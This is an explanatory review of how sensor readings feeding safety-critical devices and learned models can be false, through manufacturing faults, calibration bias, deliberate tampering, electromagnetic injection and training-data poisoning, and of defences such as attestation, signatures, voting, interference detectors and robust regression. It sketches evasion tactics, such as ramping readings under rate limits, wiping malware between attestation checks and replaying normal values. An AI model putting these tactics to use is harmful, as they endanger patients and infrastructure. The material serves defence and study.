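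In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because some gave readings that were too low. The recall covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, about half of which had already been used or expired. Other countries were affected too.

Abbott traced the fault to one of three production lines but did not say at the time what had gone wrong, according to McCarty (2025) in *Abbott mum on malfunction behind Freestyle Libre 3 recall*. A later enforcement notice, *FDA recall Z-1021-2026* (2026), gives the cause as a manufacturing problem that could let carbon build up in the sensor.

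By 14 November 2025, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to an early alert from the FDA. Of these, 57 injuries and none of the deaths occurred in the United States. The latest count on the FDA's page *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* is 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. The page's last listed update is from 4 February 2026, when the FDA announced that it had placed the recall in its most serious class.

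The 124 additional injuries did not necessarily happen after the first count. Publicity about a recall often prompts people to report earlier problems.

Falsely low readings are dangerous because the usual response to low glucose makes high glucose worse. Suppose a person's glucose is 250 mg/dL but the sensor shows 65. The person may eat sugar, skip an insulin dose, or both. Their glucose then rises further, and if the sensor keeps reading low, they may repeat the mistake. Without enough insulin, the body also starts to break down fat for energy, which can make the blood dangerously acidic.

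A falsely low glucose reading can harm a patient even if their glucose never reaches a dangerous level. A 71-year-old woman told NBC News that she had gone to the emergency department several times because her sensor showed very low glucose, according to Večernji list's *Milijuni senzora za mjerenje šećera povučeni nakon smrti pacijenata*. Finger-prick tests at the hospital showed that her glucose was normal. She said she had since become afraid to go out.

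#### Did the sensors cause the deaths?

The deaths and injuries are associated with the fault, but that does not prove the fault caused them. People with diabetes can become seriously ill while wearing a sensor that works properly. To establish the cause, investigators would need to know what the sensor showed, what the patient's true glucose level was, and whether the patient or a pump acted on the false reading.

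McCune Law Group, which represents the plaintiff in one lawsuit, says that a 68-year-old Californian's sensor showed 68 mg/dL when his glucose was 551. According to the complaint, he ate sugar to correct the supposed low and died after cardiac arrest. These are allegations, not findings by a court or regulator.

The man died on 17 November 2025, three days after the date of the FDA's first count. The FDA's total was still seven deaths in January, and the agency doesn't explain whether that includes him. Since even a death described in detail in a lawsuit may be missing from the total, the total is not a reliable measure of how many people the sensors killed.

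The US injury reports aren't a good basis for calculating risk. Dividing the 57 reports by the roughly 1.5 million sensors used or expired gives about one report for every 26,000 sensors. But some of those sensors may have expired unused, not every sensor from the production line was faulty, and some injuries may have gone unreported.

#### Did the false readings reach automated pumps?

Some of the recalled sensors may well have sent readings to automated pumps. An Abbott brochure lists four automated insulin systems that work with its Plus sensors, including the iLet and Omnipod 5. Abbott's UK *Frequently Asked Questions* about the recall explains how people with a connected pump or insulin pen can find the sensor's serial number.

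Neither document shows how many recalled sensors were connected to pumps, or whether any of the injured people used a pump. The FDA describes harm from patients' decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or delaying insulin. An automated pump would respond to a false low reading by reducing insulin, and could do so at night without any decision by the wearer, although it would not give the wearer sugar.

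Abbott's product monitoring detected the fault after users reported falsely low glucose readings, according to the company's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*. Some users could compare a reading with how they felt or with a finger-prick test, but the stored readings used to train a model usually come with no record of either.

The recall notices tell people to throw away affected sensors but do not mention the readings those sensors have already produced. A sensor worn for 14 days produces 4,032 readings, one every five minutes. If just 1% of 1.5 million sensors read low for all 14 days, they would produce about 60 million false readings. There is no public evidence that anyone trained a model on them. A developer who did could find and remove the affected records only by having kept the sensors' serial numbers.

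#### Other glucose faults

An earlier Libre 3 recall, in 2024, covered three batches with the opposite error, falsely high readings, according to the lawsuit. The FDA warned of severe low blood sugar, but only two injuries and no deaths were reported, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Safety update* (2024). Falsely high readings are more immediately dangerous, but they were associated with fewer injuries than falsely low ones, perhaps because they affected fewer sensors.

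A pump can also create a false reading from correct ones. In 2025, Tandem warned customers about a defect in the software that two of its pumps use to fill gaps in sensor data, which could make them miscalculate the glucose trend after a gap. According to the FDA, this happened when glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, and it could make the pump deliver too much or too little insulin.

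Abbott and the FDA describe no learned model in the Libre faults, and Tandem's defect was in ordinary pump software.

### A bias that enters the training data unnoticed

Pulse oximeters have also given false readings without an attacker. They clip onto a finger and estimate how much of the haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. They shine red and infrared light through the skin and compare how much of each is absorbed as the blood pulses. A calibration curve, which makers derive from tests on volunteers, converts that comparison into a percentage.

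Dark skin absorbs more light, and pulse oximeters' calibration doesn't fully correct for this. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken from hospital patients at nearly the same time. When the oximeter showed a reassuring oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed a level below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. The study used recorded race as a substitute for skin colour, so it can't show how the error changes with skin tone.

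Suppose a developer trains a model to detect dangerously low oxygen, using oximeter readings as labels. In that range of readings, about one in nine of the Black patients' examples would be labeled "safe" when the blood sample showed a dangerous level. The test data would contain the same error, as with a biased glucose sensor. Adding more patients would not help if their labels came from the same kind of device.

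In *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning under Counterfactual Thinking* (2024), Martins, Matos and colleagues trained pairs of models that were identical except that one used oximeter readings and the other used oxygen levels from blood samples. One task was to predict which patients would die in hospital. Among patients whose oximeter read more than 3 percentage points too high, the model that used blood samples identified 63% of those who died, while the one that used the oximeter identified 59%.

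That is a modest difference of four more missed deaths for every 100. In this task, the oximeter affected only one of the model's inputs, and the label did not depend on it. The effect could be larger when the oximeter also supplies the label. The study measured predictions, not treatment, so it doesn't show that anyone died because of the model.

This bias is in one way harder to detect than the Libre fault, because there is no defective batch to recall and the oximeter may be working as its maker intended.

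### Sensors that people falsified on purpose

In 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an blocked the inlets of air-quality monitors with cotton gauze to lower the pollution readings. They were later convicted, and China's Supreme People's Court published the case in 2018 as Guiding Case 104. The court treated the blocked inlets as damage to a computer system, even though nobody had altered any software. The readings were used for public reporting and enforcement, and there is no indication that a learned model was involved.

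Attackers have also replayed old readings to hide sabotage. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and repeated them while it interfered with the equipment, so operators and safety software received readings that looked normal. The control system used fixed rules, not a learned model.

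Satellite-navigation spoofing now affects airliners every day. A transmitter sends false satellite signals, causing a receiver to calculate the wrong position or time. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and other aviation staff, reported in 2024 that the number of affected flights had risen from about 300 a day in January to 1,500 a day in August. Much of this spoofing occurs near war zones and may be aimed at drones rather than airliners.

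The affected aircraft may give false warnings that they are about to hit the ground. If this happens repeatedly, crews may ignore the warnings or switch them off. The receivers and warning systems use fixed formulas, so these incidents do not involve machine learning either.

The public record on connected medical devices consists mostly of vulnerabilities and precautions. In their 2024 study, Elnawawy and colleagues said that nobody had reported a real attack on a blood glucose management system of the kind they tested. They cite a recall of about 500,000 pacemakers as a security breach, but the news report they reference describes a risk of hacking. They also mention that Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, had his implant's wireless function switched off because he feared an attack. Neither example shows that an attacker harmed a patient.

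### How much does the lack of known cases show?

The published examples reviewed here include no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a life-critical model's training data through its sensors. Abtahi and colleagues' hospital scenarios are projections, not incidents. Confirmed cases may exist elsewhere, because this review did not include a complete search of incident databases. Even a complete search could miss attacks that investigators recorded as faults.

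The value of this silence depends on how often investigators would recognise poisoning. Suppose they would identify and publish one case in 100, and that cases come to light independently. If n cases have happened, the chance that none has become public is

0.99ⁿ.

With ten cases, that chance is about 90%, so we could conclude very little from the absence of known cases. With 300 cases, it falls to about 5%, so the absence would be fairly good evidence against poisoning on that scale. Nobody knows the real detection rate, but if investigators recognised half of all cases, even ten would be very unlikely to all go unrecognised.

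The chance of detecting poisoning through sensors is probably low, because the logged values and the poisoned model can both look normal. After an injury, investigators might examine the device but not the data its model learned from months earlier. If they found false readings, they would still have to show that someone had caused them on purpose.

Even ordinary device problems can be hard to track. The UK regulator, the MHRA, has asked patients to report safety problems with glucose monitors and pumps without delay. According to MedTech Dive, the US FDA sent Beta Bionics a warning letter about how the company handled complaints of severe high and low blood sugar linked to its automated insulin system. Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue* reports that, after the Libre recall, some users in New Zealand did not seem to have received or understood the notices.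 Health services there were contacting about 1,800 people.

The lack of known cases is better evidence against attacks that cause widespread, obvious harm than against attacks on single patients. If a poisoned model injured hundreds of people, someone would probably notice the injuries, as users and Abbott did with the faulty sensors. An attack on one patient would be much easier to mistake for a sensor fault, a wrong dose or the patient's illness.

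## Can a reading be checked at the edge?

A device can check where a reading came from and whether it is plausible, but it can rarely check whether the reading is true. That would take a second, trusted measurement, which most edge devices don't have. For example, a glucose monitor has a single filament under the skin. A finger-prick test could expose an error, but only if someone has a reason to do one.

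In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) connected an electrocardiogram machine to a patient simulator that imitated ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that kills within minutes. They transmitted an electromagnetic signal shaped like a normal heartbeat, and the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats a minute. The set-up favoured the attack, because two of the machine's leads hung loose within 5 centimetres of the antenna. But the machine's software was working normally, so if it had signed the false reading with a secret key, the signature would have been valid.

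### What each security mechanism proves

Secure boot checks a device's software each time the device starts. *RTFM* (2024) describes how a small program built permanently into the processor checks the maker's signature on a second program, the boot loader, which then checks the signature on the firmware. The maker installs the keys for these checks at the factory and keeps the private signing key. A successful start shows that someone with the private key approved the firmware, but the firmware may still contain mistakes.

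Secure boot also can't detect tampering after the device has started. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) therefore separates integrity at start-up from integrity while the device runs, which an outside party can check by remote attestation. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) describes how this works on devices with 64 kilobytes of memory or less. A trusted server sends the device a new challenge each time, so a compromised device can't reuse an old answer. The device uses a secret key to compute a code from the challenge and the contents of its program memory, and the server checks that the code matches the approved software.

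Cirne, Sousa and colleagues (2025) explain in *RunPBA* that an attacker can compromise a device after one attestation check and erase the traces before the next. If a server checks a glucose monitor every hour, malware that runs for 50 minutes and then deletes itself can falsify ten readings.

An attacker can also misuse approved software without changing it, by making the processor jump between existing pieces of code in an order the programmer never intended. A check of program memory would not detect this. Cirne and colleagues built a system that detects many such jumps as they happen, using a security feature of some newer processors. It slowed the device by 1.1% on one set of test programs and 4.7% on another, but only two processor designs for small devices had the feature at the time. According to *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, 2025), earlier methods suited small devices poorly, partly because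 the record of a program's path grows as the program runs and the device has to send all of it.

A signature on each reading protects the data itself. *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* (2018) describes a sensor that derives its signing key from tiny manufacturing differences in its chip, which makes the key hard to copy. The signature shows that the reading came from that chip, is recent, and hasn't been changed since it was signed. However, any later processing invalidates the signature. If a phone smooths the readings or converts their units, it has to sign the result itself, and the recipient has to trust the phone as well as the sensor.

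Provenance records extend this protection to the whole path a reading takes. *Security Approaches for Data Provenance in the Internet of Things* (2024), a systematic review, describes a scheme in which every packet carries a sequence number, the reading and information about its origin and path. A gap in the sequence numbers reveals a missing packet. But a provenance record can't correct a reading that was false when it was first recorded. *IoT Notary* (2021) proposes that a controller produce a verifiable log of sensor data, because the sensors lack the computing power to do it themselves. The scheme assumes that nobody can tamper with the sensors.

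### The gap between the sensor and the signature

All of these guarantees apply only once the reading is a number inside a chip. *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) presents a design that starts protecting the reading close to the physical signal. Its hardware lets only authorised software read the pins through which sensor signals enter the processor, even if an attacker has compromised all the other software on the device. But if interference has already changed the voltage on a pin, the authorised software will read the wrong voltage.

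Security researchers call this problem sensor-crypto separation. *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication* (2020) proposes a partial remedy for sensors whose wiring an attacker could reach. Before installation, the maker applies alternating currents at many frequencies to the sensor and stores its responses. The device later repeats a few of these tests to prove that the same sensor is still attached. The method can distinguish sensors of the same model as well as different models.

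Such a test would catch a swapped sensor but not a genuine sensor in the wrong place, such as an incubator probe that has come loose from the baby's skin. It may also miss hardware that someone altered before the maker recorded the responses, like the sensor Trojans that Wang and colleagues designed to pass short factory tests.

### What the checks cost on a small device

Cryptography is practical for a sensor that reports every few minutes but can be too slow for one that reports hundreds of times a second. The table lists times for small processors. ECDSA is a widely used signature method, and ML-DSA, Falcon and SLH-DSA are newer ones designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

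| Task | Processor | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sign with ECDSA | Cortex-M0+ at 125 MHz | 92.6 ms |
| Check an ECDSA signature | Cortex-M0+ at 125 MHz | 321.4 ms |
| Sign with ML-DSA-44 | Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz | 23–72 ms, depending on available memory |
| Sign with Falcon-512 | Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz | About 80 ms and 11 KB of memory |
| Sign with SLH-DSA-128 | Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz | 2.2 s (fast version) or 46 s (small version) |
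| Attest 4 KB of memory | A very small controller | 450 ms |

*Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) measures the Cortex-M0+ times. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) calculates the Cortex-M4 times from published processor cycle counts. *MADEA* (2025) reports the attestation time, which is for an earlier system.

A glucose monitor's battery can easily supply the energy to sign every reading. One ECDSA signature uses about 7.3 millijoules at the power given in the Cortex-M0+ datasheet. Signing all 288 readings in a day would take about 2.1 joules, and a typical coin cell holds more than 2,000. A heart monitor that takes 250 samples a second would have to sign them in blocks, because the same processor can produce only about ten signatures a second.

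The newer methods may need more energy or less, depending on the hardware and the task, so a maker would need to measure its own device. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) reports that signing with ML-DSA-44 took 19% to 24% more energy than with ECDSA on 32-bit devices, but only 1.3% more on a Raspberry Pi 4. It also estimates from the datasheet that, on the Cortex-M0+, a full cycle of creating keys, signing and checking took about half as much energy with ML-DSA-44 as with ECDSA.

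The size of the signatures can matter more than the time they take. With ML-DSA-44, a device sends 2,536 bytes for each record it signs separately. To save data, it can compute a short code called a hash for each record, combine the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and sign that one. This reduces the total to 140 bytes per record for batches of 100, and 118 for batches of 1,000. But a glucose monitor takes 8 hours and 20 minutes to collect 100 readings. Batch signing therefore suits a training log, but a pump that needs the latest reading immediately must authenticate it another way.

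Attestation takes longer on devices with more memory. At 450 milliseconds per 4 kilobytes, attesting a device with 64 kilobytes would take about 7 seconds. A glucose monitor has time for this between readings, but a brake controller doesn't. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) notes that vehicle controllers must start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, and that checking the whole firmware image generally takes longer. Some researchers propose finishing the check in the background, so the controller would start working before the check is complete.

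*MADEA* describes a way to attest less often. A gateway learns which addresses a device normally contacts and how long its packets are, and it requests attestation only when it detects something unusual. This can work well against malware that contacts an attacker's server. But if malware changes a glucose value from 100 to 300 and sends it to the usual server in a packet of the usual length, the gateway detects nothing unusual and doesn't request attestation.

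### Range and rate limits

The simplest check on a reading's content is a fixed limit. Suppose a glucose monitor takes a reading every five minutes and rejects values outside 40 to 400 mg/dL and any change of more than 20 between readings. An attacker can still raise the reading from 100 to 300 in ten steps of 20, which takes 50 minutes. If the maximum change were 5, the attack would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, but the monitor would also reject many real rises after meals.

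Range limits are good at catching unit mistakes and broken wires but much weaker against someone who knows the limits. When Elnawawy and colleagues attacked a glucose forecaster, none of their false readings exceeded the highest value in the real data, so a range check based on those data would have accepted them all.

### Physical models and active tests

A physical model can catch readings that look normal separately but don't fit together. Suppose a water tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, and its flow meters show 2 cubic metres entering and 1 leaving each hour. The level should rise by 10 centimetres an hour. If the level sensor shows no change, at least one of the three instruments is wrong or the tank is leaking, but the model can't determine which.

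Measurement error lets an attacker make small changes without being detected. If each flow meter is accurate to 2%, the expected rise could be wrong by 6 millimetres an hour, so the check has to tolerate a gap of that size. An attacker who stays just within that tolerance can shift the reported level by 14 centimetres in a day. Comparing the total change over a day doesn't help much, because a small flow meter error also adds up over that time.

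Some devices can test a reading by acting on the thing they measure. Foo Kune and colleagues proposed one such test for heart implants. Immediately after a real heartbeat, the heart muscle can't contract again for a short time, even if the implant stimulates it. The implant therefore sends a small pulse just after each beat it detects. If the beat was real, the implant's lead should pick up no further peak for about 200 milliseconds. If another peak appears, either the muscle has contracted, so the first beat was false, or someone is injecting a signal. In both cases the implant should treat the reading as unreliable.

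The researchers tried the test only on a computer model of the heart and said it needed further medical study. The test depends on the heart responding within a few hundredths of a second. An insulin pump has no equivalent, because a test dose would take an hour or more to show its full effect and could harm the patient.

### Neighbouring sensors and reference stations

Air-quality monitoring provides some field experience of comparing sensors, because many cities already have accurate government stations. *Comprehensive Monitoring of Air Pollution Hotspots Using Sparse Sensor Networks* (2024) describes a deployment of 28 low-cost sensors alongside 32 public ones in an Indian city. The researchers considered the low-cost sensors good enough because they were quality-checked and regularly maintained and calibrated, and because the study averaged pollution over at least 24 hours.

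Averaging reduces random errors but not bias. If each five-minute reading has an independent random error of about 20 micrograms per cubic metre, the average of a day's 288 readings has an error of about 1.2. If the sensor always reads 20 too low, the average is also 20 too low, and only calibration against a better instrument removes that error.

*Secure and Trusted Crowdsensing for Outdoor Air Quality Monitoring* (Marche, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) reviews projects in which members of the public, buses or shared bicycles carry the sensors. Some projects use readings from government stations to check or correct their own. But most don't fully describe how they process the data or how uncertain the sensors' measurements are. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a difference of 10 micrograms per cubic metre between two sensors is suspicious or ordinary.

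Comparison with neighbours also conflicts with the reason for having so many sensors, which is to find pollution that the government stations miss, such as on a single street. Software that rejects every reading that differs from its neighbours will also reject accurate readings from that street.

When no reference station is nearby, software can estimate what a sensor should report. *Can We Enhance the Quality of Mobile Crowdsensing Data Without Ground Truth?* (2024) presents a method that predicts the value from past data and gives each contributor a reputation. The paper reports high accuracy in identifying malicious contributors. But the predictions will be wrong if the past data were wrong, and a patient attacker could report honestly for months to earn a good reputation.

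The reference can be wrong as well, as it was in Xi'an. If a technician uses a faulty reference monitor to calibrate the low-cost sensors nearby, those sensors will share its error and still agree with one another. Calibrating a medical device during an attack can also introduce an error. If interference raises a glucose monitor's reading by 50 while the patient enters a finger-prick result, the monitor subtracts 50 to match that result. Once the interference stops, it reads 50 too low.

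### When does voting work?

Voting can remove a false reading even when nobody knows which sensor produced it. If 2f + 1 sensors measure the same quantity and no more than f of the readings are false, the median always falls within the range of the true readings. A median higher than every true reading would have at least f + 1 readings below it, but only f readings rank below the median. The same reasoning rules out a median lower than every true reading.

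Three sensors can therefore tolerate one false reading, and five can tolerate two. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but can't settle it.

The benefit depends on sensors failing independently. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false reading at any given time. With three independent sensors, the chance that at least two are false is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. That is more than 30 times better than one sensor. But if the three sensors come from the same batch, and the 1% is the chance that the whole batch is defective, they all fail together. The chance of a false median is then still 1%, and two of the three sensors have added nothing except false confidence.

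Real sensors are usually in between. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the chance of a false median is about 0.12%, four times the figure for independent sensors. Most of that chance comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth and fifth sensor of the same kind would barely reduce the risk.

The Libre 3 defect came from a single production line, so several sensors from that line could have given the same falsely low reading. Shared wiring can also make sensors give matching wrong readings during an attack. Sensors with different makers, measuring principles and power supplies are less likely to fail together, but they are more expensive, and few patients would want to wear three.

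### Detecting the injected signal

Some defences look for interference instead of judging the reading. Foo Kune and colleagues suggested adding a reference conductor, a piece of wire that isn't connected to anything the device needs to measure. Any signal on it must come from the surroundings. The device then calculates a contamination level,

contamination = A / A₀,

where A is the average strength of the signal on the wire and A₀ is its strength in a quiet environment. In open air, interference stopped a pacemaker from pacing when the contamination level reached about 2.1, so a device could raise an alarm before then. It could also use the signal on the wire to estimate how much interference had reached the heart lead, and subtract it. This correction was poor for the first few heartbeats after an attack began and then improved quickly.

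Distance also gives patients some protection. In open air, the researchers could disrupt heart implants from 1 to 2 metres away. When they put the implant and its leads in salt water to imitate the body, the range fell to less than 5 centimetres.

Many image sensors already contain something like a reference conductor. Covered pixels along the sensor's edge never receive light, and the camera uses them to set its level for black. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the values of these pixels varied within each frame and raised an alarm when the variation passed a threshold. They tested four image sensors and set each threshold so that the rate of missed attacks equalled the rate of false alarms. That rate was between 0.9% and 4.2%. The check took 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry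 Pi, whereas a neural network that detected attacks almost perfectly took 100 to 200 milliseconds.

Zhang and colleagues argue that long runs of errors are practically impossible. At an error rate of 2.7%, the chance of 30 wrong results in a row, or one second of video, is 0.027³⁰, less than 1 in 10⁴⁷. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But a faulty power supply could disturb every frame for an hour, and an attacker who finds a signal weak enough to pass once can keep using it. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a weak signal would do little damage. In their tests, the detector stopped responding at a distance of 20 centimetres, where the images also looked normal. But they judged the images by eye, and a model that processes them might still be affected.

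Even so, this is one of the better-tested defences. In *SoK: Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 studies of electromagnetic attacks and defences. They counted over 70 papers on attacks since 2013 and found that research on defences had fallen behind. Many of the attack papers end with a short list of possible but untested defences, which can make the problem look easier to solve than it is.

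According to the review, the main weakness of interference detectors is that they cannot reliably distinguish an attack from harmless noise. The review also questions the value of metal shielding, because a shield that weakens interference by a factor of 10,000, about what Foo Kune and colleagues achieved on a webcam, fails if the attacker transmits with 10,000 times the power. The shield may still be worth having. Because the power of a radio signal falls roughly with the square of the distance, the same shield would reduce an attack range of 10 metres to about 10 centimetres, and an attacker that close to an incubator would be easy to notice.

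Replacing electrical cables with optical fibre gives stronger protection because light is immune to this kind of interference, but requires an expensive redesign. Another method switches the sensor's sampling on and off in a secret pattern. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern is likely to leave a signal where there should be none. Jiang, Long and colleagues rate checks of this kind as highly robust in their summary table but moderately robust in the text, so their ratings are best read as rough judgements.

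### Why are nearly all the alarms false?

A test that is right 99.9% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms if false readings are rare. Suppose 10,000 glucose monitors each send a reading every five minutes. That makes 2.88 million readings a day. If 1 in 100,000 is false, there are about 29 false readings. A test that detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of true readings gives these results:

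- It catches about 27 of the 29 false readings.
- It raises about 2,880 false alarms.
- In total, it raises about 2,907 alarms, of which fewer than 1 in 100 are right.

In general, the share of alarms that are right is

dp / (dp + a(1 − p)),

where d is the detection rate, a is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of readings that are false. Improving d from 95% to 100% would catch one or two more false readings a day and leave the 2,880 false alarms unchanged. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, which is the same as the rate of false readings.

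The same test works much better when false readings are common.

| Share of readings that are false | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 27 | 2,880 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,736 | 2,877 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 27,360 | 2,851 | 91% |

Detectors look better in laboratory tests than they would in use, partly because attacks are much more common in the tests. A researcher may attack half of the test recordings, whereas a hospital might not see an attack in ten years.

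If the false alarms are spread evenly, about a quarter of the patients get at least one every day. If staff spend five minutes on each alarm, the checks take 242 hours a day, which is the work of about 30 people on eight-hour shifts. Staff would soon start to ignore the alarms.

Waiting for two alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, or about three a day, if errors were independent. But errors in consecutive readings are often related. Someone who sleeps on a glucose sensor can press on it and lower its readings for an hour, which might cause 12 alarms in a row. Waiting also misses any false reading that occurs alone and delays every genuine warning by five minutes.

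A better second step is to get a different kind of evidence. For example, the monitor could prompt the patient to do a finger-prick test only when a reading fails the check and would lead to a large dose. This would miss some false readings, but it would focus the patient's effort on those most likely to cause harm.

### Is it an emergency, drift, a fault or an attack?

Suppose a patient's glucose reading falls from 140 to 55 mg/dL in half an hour. The patient may have taken too much insulin, the sensor may be failing, or someone may be interfering with it. All three can produce the same numbers, so no analysis of those numbers alone can distinguish them.

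Slower changes are just as ambiguous. *A Survey on Intelligent Internet of Things* (2024) lists gradual wear, equipment failure and security breaches as causes of drift in sensor data. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) gives a more exact definition. If X is the input and Y is the right answer, then

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X),

and drift is a change in this joint probability. In virtual drift, only P(X) changes. A patient who starts a new diet may have high readings more often, while each reading still means what it did before. In real drift, P(Y | X) changes. A new medicine might cause glucose to fall faster from the same starting point.

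A device can detect virtual drift by comparing recent inputs with old ones. To detect real drift, it also needs the correct answers. In glucose forecasting, those answers come from the same sensor as the inputs, so false readings can look like real drift or hide it.

An independent measurement is the most useful extra evidence. If a finger-prick test also shows 55, the sensor's reading was correct and the patient needs sugar. If the finger-prick shows 140, the sensor's reading was false because of a fault or an attack. If the sensor and finger-prick tests agree over several weeks but the model's forecasts get worse, concept drift is the likely cause and retraining may help.

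Separating faults from attacks usually takes data from more than one device:

| Evidence | More likely with a fault | More likely with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices are affected | Same batch, age or calibration | Same place, gateway or patient |
| What happens when the device moves | The error continues | The error stops, if the cause was signal injection |
| Reference conductor or covered pixels | Quiet | Disturbed, though harmless interference looks similar |
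| Attestation and firmware records | Approved software | Unapproved software or an unexplained update |
| Sensor's own log compared with the server's | They match | They differ, if someone changed the data in transit |

None of these signs is conclusive. A dishonest supplier can make an attack follow a batch number, and a faulty update can look like tampering. Several of the comparisons also depend on records that a small device may not keep, such as its original readings, serial number and firmware version.

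The patient can't wait for that investigation. When a monitor shows 55, the safest first step is to do a finger-prick test at once, or treat the low reading as real if no test is available. Unnecessary sugar usually does less immediate harm than untreated severe hypoglycaemia. But giving more sugar without a test risks the kind of injury linked to the Libre 3 defect.

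## Can a model be trained safely on data that may be poisoned?

A developer with a year of stored readings can spend weeks examining them and comparing thousands of patients before training a model, whereas a patient whose glucose monitor shows 55 mg/dL has to act within minutes. But the developer can't check old readings with a finger-prick test, so every defence at this stage depends on an assumption about the poisoned data, such as how much there is, what it looks like or which devices it came from.

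### Discarding the records that fit worst

TRIM, the method that Jagielski and colleagues developed, assumes that the developer knows how many records are poisoned. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a random subset as large as the honest data and fit the model to it.
2. Calculate the error of every record under that model.
3. Keep the same number of records as before, but choose those with the smallest errors, and fit the model again.
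4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the kept records stops changing.

In the earlier dosing example, 98 clean records had x = 1 and y = 1, and two poisoned records had x = 5 and y = 0. A model fitted to all 100 has w = 0.66, so its predictions are off by 0.34 on the clean records and by 3.31 on the poisoned ones. TRIM therefore drops the two poisoned records, and w returns to 1.

If the developer thinks only one record is poisoned, the other poisoned record stays in the data. Then w = 98 / (98 + 25) = 0.80, and every dose is a fifth too low. Guessing ten would do no harm in this example because the genuine records are all the same, but in real data it would remove the records of eight genuine patients.

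In tests on warfarin doses, loans and house prices, TRIM kept the squared error of ridge regression and LASSO no more than 1% above the error without poison. It took about 0.02 seconds on the warfarin and house data. On house prices, LASSO's error was 6% lower than without poison, perhaps because TRIM also discarded some unusual but genuine sales. In all of these tests, TRIM was run with a correct count of the poisoned records, which a real developer wouldn't have.

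Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. For ordinary least squares,

error on most honest records ≤ error without poison / (1 − a),

where a is the number of poisoned records per honest record. With one poisoned record for every five honest ones, the squared error can rise by at most a quarter, whatever the attacker does. But the limit doesn't cover every patient, because up to a fifth of the honest records can fall outside it in this case. It also applies only to the best possible choice of records to keep, and TRIM may not find that choice.

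The dosing example shows how TRIM can fail. With 20 poisoned records instead of two, least squares gives w = 0.16. The model's error is 0.84 on the clean records and 0.82 on the poisoned ones, so the poisoned records fit slightly better. TRIM recovers w = 1 from about 45% of its possible random starts. From the rest, it discards 20 clean records and settles at w = 0.13, which is worse than no defence. Running TRIM several times and keeping the result with the lowest error would solve the problem here. Jagielski and colleagues tested poisoning rates of up to 20% and did not report such a failure, so it may be rare in real data.

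### Estimating how much poison there is

Müller and colleagues tested TRIM on data that were 4% poisoned, giving it wrong estimates of that percentage. When the estimate was too low, some poisoned records remained. When it was too high, TRIM removed genuine records and the model became less accurate on new cases.

Their own method, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of guesses and compares the errors on the records it keeps. These are the results for the dosing example with two poisoned records:

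| Records dropped | w | Average squared error on the kept records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

The error falls steeply while poison remains and then levels off. iTrim selects the first guess whose error is nearly the same as the previous guess's. In this example that guess is three, so iTrim discards one honest record along with the poison.

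On the warfarin data with 2% poison, iTrim lowered the median error across seven models from 11.07 to 8.51, almost the same as the 8.49 without poison. Poisoning reduced acceptable doses by a median of 21% without iTrim and zero with it. Across 26 datasets, iTrim did better than a version of TRIM that assumed 14% poison, especially when the true share was much lower than 14%. iTrim took an average of 1.6 minutes per dataset.

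There are two reasons for caution. First, the attack in these tests switched each dose to the opposite extreme, which makes the levelling-off easy to see. Smaller changes could smooth the curve and make the right guess harder to find. Second, the published rule compares each guess with an earlier one, so the result can never be zero. With the six guesses that Müller and colleagues used, from 0 to 14%, the rule would discard about 2.7% of an unpoisoned dataset.

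### Why Huber regression passed one test and failed another

Huber regression keeps every record but limits the influence of large errors, so it does not require an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It almost completely withstood the 2% attack on warfarin doses but failed against the optimised attack of Jagielski and colleagues.

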